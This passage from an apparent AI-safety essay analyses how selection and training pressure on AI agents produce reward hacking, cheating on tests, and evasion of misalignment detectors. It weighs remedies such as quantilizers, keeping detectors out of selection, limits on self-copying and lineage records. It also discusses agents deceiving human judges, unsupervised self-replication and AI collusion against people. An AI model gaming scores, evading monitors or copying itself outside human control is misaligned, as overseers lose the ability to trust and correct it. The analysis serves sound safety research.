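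Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its score. With λ = 1 and three answers scoring 1, 2 and 3, it picks the top answer 67 percent of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-n always picks it. This limits the damage if gaming has slightly inflated the top answer's score. But if the inflated score is 100, that answer is picked almost every time. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by first converting scores to percentiles, and a developer worried about rare, enormous scoring errors should probably do the same.

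*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots. Without selection, 43.8 percent of attempts completed the task safely. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at some settings, but making the selection very soft lost most of the gain.

Another approach changes the score instead of the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty to answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, because the model's scores for them are the least reliable. On reasoning tests, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, but with the penalty it kept improving. The method will sometimes reject a good answer for being original, and it offers little protection against cheating that resembles familiar answers.

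*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimization is worthwhile, since it restricts an agent's good plans as much as its bad ones. It describes myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, as more promising. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training can reward it for writing weak tests, because they are easier to pass. In myopic training, an overseer judges whether the tests look useful when the agent writes them. This removes the incentive for multi-step tricks, but an agent can still gain by impressing the overseer, which is the weakness Harris wanted to avoid.

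### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a form of limited selection with a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 1,000, however highly that action scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same limit for expected cost, which here is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

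Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. Choosing the best of 16 answers can make any one answer at most 16 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, because the model has only 16 chances to produce it.

Quantilization's guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. That question is hard to answer for AI agents. If a model cheats in 6 percent of its attempts and every cheat scores in the top tenth, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth (q = 0.1) will cheat 60 percent of the time.

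Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated games whose scores could be gamed. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward, although Carey wanted it to travel. Agents trained with conventional reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the true measure. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation of human players only in the jumping game, at the strictest setting, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The study therefore gives good evidence against optimizing a bad score, but only weakly supports quantilizing over imitation.

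Repeated selection weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a breeder keeps a random sample from the top half of the population each generation. The limit on a trick's share of the population doubles each time, because each generation starts from the last generation's winners. A trick that starts in one agent in 10,000 and always scores in the top half can spread to the whole population in 14 generations. To keep the original guarantee, the breeder would have to draw new candidates from the trusted distribution each generation and give up the accumulated gains.

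### Detectors used to select and detectors used to watch

A developer with a test for cheating can penalise a model whenever the test flags it, discard flagged models, or only record the results. These uses differ greatly in how well the test detects cheating later.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that developers should use misalignment detectors to check finished models but never to train models. Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce a model that cheats when unobserved. A detector flags 90 percent of these models and 5 percent of the honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged model and starts a fresh run, the first model to pass has about a 1.2 percent chance of being one that cheats.

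Suppose the developer instead trains each model until the detector stops flagging it. If half the cheating models stop cheating and the other half learn to evade the detector, 5 percent of the finished models still cheat, and the detector can't find any of them. In this example, training against the detector gives a better result only if fewer than about 12 percent of the cheating models learn to evade it.

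Training against a monitor can make a model behave better or teach it to evade the monitor, and it isn't obvious which will happen. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses monitors that read a model's written reasoning, argues that training on stand-ins for good behaviour can help produce it. The essay cites a study of lie detectors by the research group FAR. According to the study's title, lie detectors can "Induce Honesty or Evasion". Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning produced a lot of evasion.

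MacDermott's argument depends on each new run being independent of the last. When a breeder uses a detector to choose parents, the next generation descends from agents that passed, so inherited traits that help agents evade the detector can build up, as they did in the audit example. Discarding flagged agents from a breeding population is therefore much closer to training against the detector than to validating with it.

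The safest way to use a detector is to investigate why it flagged an agent without changing that agent's fitness score. If the alarm leads a developer to a faulty test, repairing the test removes the reward for cheating without rewarding evasion. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop is also selecting agents by the detector's output, only more slowly. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable, because a company cannot leave a dangerous agent running just to preserve its measurements.

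Developers also can't hold back every test, because almost anything they train on is somehow connected to good behaviour. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends training on some measures and holding others back to evaluate the result. Developers could reasonably train on measures that are hard to game, and hold back those that an agent could easily game or that would be hard to replace.

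Hendrycks proposes building an "artificial conscience" into the agent. This separate module would check each action the agent is considering and block immoral ones. It could work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. But if training continues with the module in place, the training will reinforce harmful actions that the module fails to detect.

Hendrycks suggests combining several imperfect defences, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Three independent checks that each miss 20 percent of cheats would miss only 0.8 percent when combined. Selection undermines that independence, because the agents that survive are the ones that get past all three checks. Adding checks helps most if some of them don't affect which agents reproduce.

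### Control over copying

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They argue that weaker control would select for AI systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Imperfect control selects for unauthorised copies that evade it, but it can still prevent escape by keeping the number of copies small. If each unauthorised copy makes 0.9 further copies on average before someone deletes it, the line dies out after about ten copies in total. If tighter control lowers the average to 0.5, the line dies out after about two. If one copy in 1,000 produces a variant that can evade deletion, the tighter control reduces the chance that such a variant ever arises from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

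Complete control of open-weight models is also no longer possible, because nobody can recall the published copies. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to an agent that has no responsible person behind it, but that would not stop an agent from spreading across hijacked television boxes. Central control would require rival companies and governments to accept the same authority, and would give that authority a great deal of power.

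Müller and colleagues argue for early action by comparing the situation to the period before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how animal viruses could reach people and stricter rules could have limited the routes. The comparison is a clearer argument for controls on self-copying agents, whose capabilities researchers have demonstrated, than for central control of all AI development.

Rana and Singh offer something closer to a working rule. They would have regulators assess whether a system has five properties:

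- it can start new instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, code or weights persist in later versions
- it has some way to vary them
- rewards, popularity or survival select among the versions
- it has access to outside tools and resources

An agent might rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. An ordinary review of the underlying model could miss these changes.

Before release, developers of high-impact systems would then have to ensure that agents cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, give each variant a signature that the developer can revoke, and test whether the agent accepts shutdown. These conditions are practical for agents that a company hosts but much weaker for open models, because someone running a private copy can ignore the signature.

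Most of Rana and Singh's thresholds are also prohibitions rather than measurements. Evaluators could instead measure the average number of unsupervised successors each copy leaves, and investigate if it is near one. They would also need to check whether successors inherit differences that affect how many copies they leave.

### Records, ancestors and controls

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and model merges. An auditor who finds a trick in one agent can then identify the relatives that may have inherited it. Ancestry information helped researchers stop the evasion in Avida and expose agent 114's trick. However, the records don't capture traits that spread by imitation, and they help only if someone examines them.

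Developers who keep working copies of an agent's ancestors can undo a bad change, as OpenAI did with HH, and run old versions on new tests. Reverting to an ancestor is safe only if that ancestor predates the problem.

Keeping ancestors in the population, as Harris does with locked copies, preserves any agent with high fitness, including a successful deceiver. Harris recommends something like locking only for people who believe they can accurately estimate an AI's true usefulness. Developers without such an estimate should archive ancestors for comparison instead of letting them compete.

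Neutral controls, which are runs where survival is random, help developers choose the right remedy for gaming, though they don't reduce it directly. If a trait spreads just as fast in the control, changing the score won't stop it, and the developer should change the mutation operator. A control run can take as much compute as the real one, so it is much easier to justify when evolving prompts than when training a large model.

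### When honesty pays

Developers can apply all these measures and still lose customers to a rival that cheats successfully. Whether honesty survives competition depends on what cheating gains and what it risks. Let g be the extra profit from cheating on one job and q the chance of getting caught. If a caught cheat loses future business worth V and pays a penalty L, honesty is more profitable when

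q(V + L) > g.

Suppose faking the work on a job saves an agent's owner $50, and clients notice one fake in ten. Faking then loses money on average only if the owner loses more than $500 each time a client notices. If clients notice only one fake in 100, that loss must exceed $5,000.

Reputation supplies V when clients come back, learn how the work turned out and share what they know, as airline passengers did about crashes. The bidding experiment had little of this, and its client never received the website. An agent that can start again under a new name has almost no reputation to lose, so clients would need to judge its developer or its recorded lineage.

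Auditing raises q, the chance of getting caught. If V and L total $1,000, honesty is more profitable in the $50 example once q exceeds 5 percent. An auditor that checks one job in ten and recognises half of the fakes just reaches that level. But if sellers choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors will get more business.

Liability supplies L, and can protect people whom reputation does not protect, such as the customers of two sellers that together keep prices high. An agent has no property, so the penalty has to fall on whoever built or deployed it. Even then, a small company may not have enough money to pay for a large disaster, and injured people may not be able to trace the harm to one agent.

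All this assumes that AI agents still need people's business or that courts can still hold their owners accountable. If neither is true, Hendrycks suggests, cooperative AIs could band together to restrain selfish ones, an arrangement he calls an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one AI became stronger than the rest combined, or if the group colluded against people.

Researchers have tested few of these choices on evolving populations of language-model agents, so the ratings in the table rest partly on related evidence.

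| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective scoring | Flattery and other deception of human judges | Theory for deception of people; many cases of agents gaming automated scorers |
| Scoring several traits | Loss of qualities the score leaves out | One clear experiment on the loss, none on the remedy |
| Held-out tests | Mistaking luck or gaming for progress | Good, unless the tests share a flaw |
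| Weaker selection or early stopping | Harm from selecting too hard on a flawed score | Strong for reward models, little for breeding |
| Quantilizers | Rare, extreme actions | Proven limit, mixed results in three games |
| Detectors kept out of selection | Evolved or trained evasion | Sound argument, supported by Avida and one Google training run |
| Limits on copying | Spread without human control | Mostly theory and biological analogy |
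| Lineage records and archived ancestors | Untraced tricks and bad updates | Good in small experiments, a few cases in practice |
| Neutral controls | Mistaking mutation bias for selection | Good for diagnosis, no direct effect on gaming |
| Reputation, audits and liability | Cheating that wins business | Good in aviation, only small simulations for AI agents |
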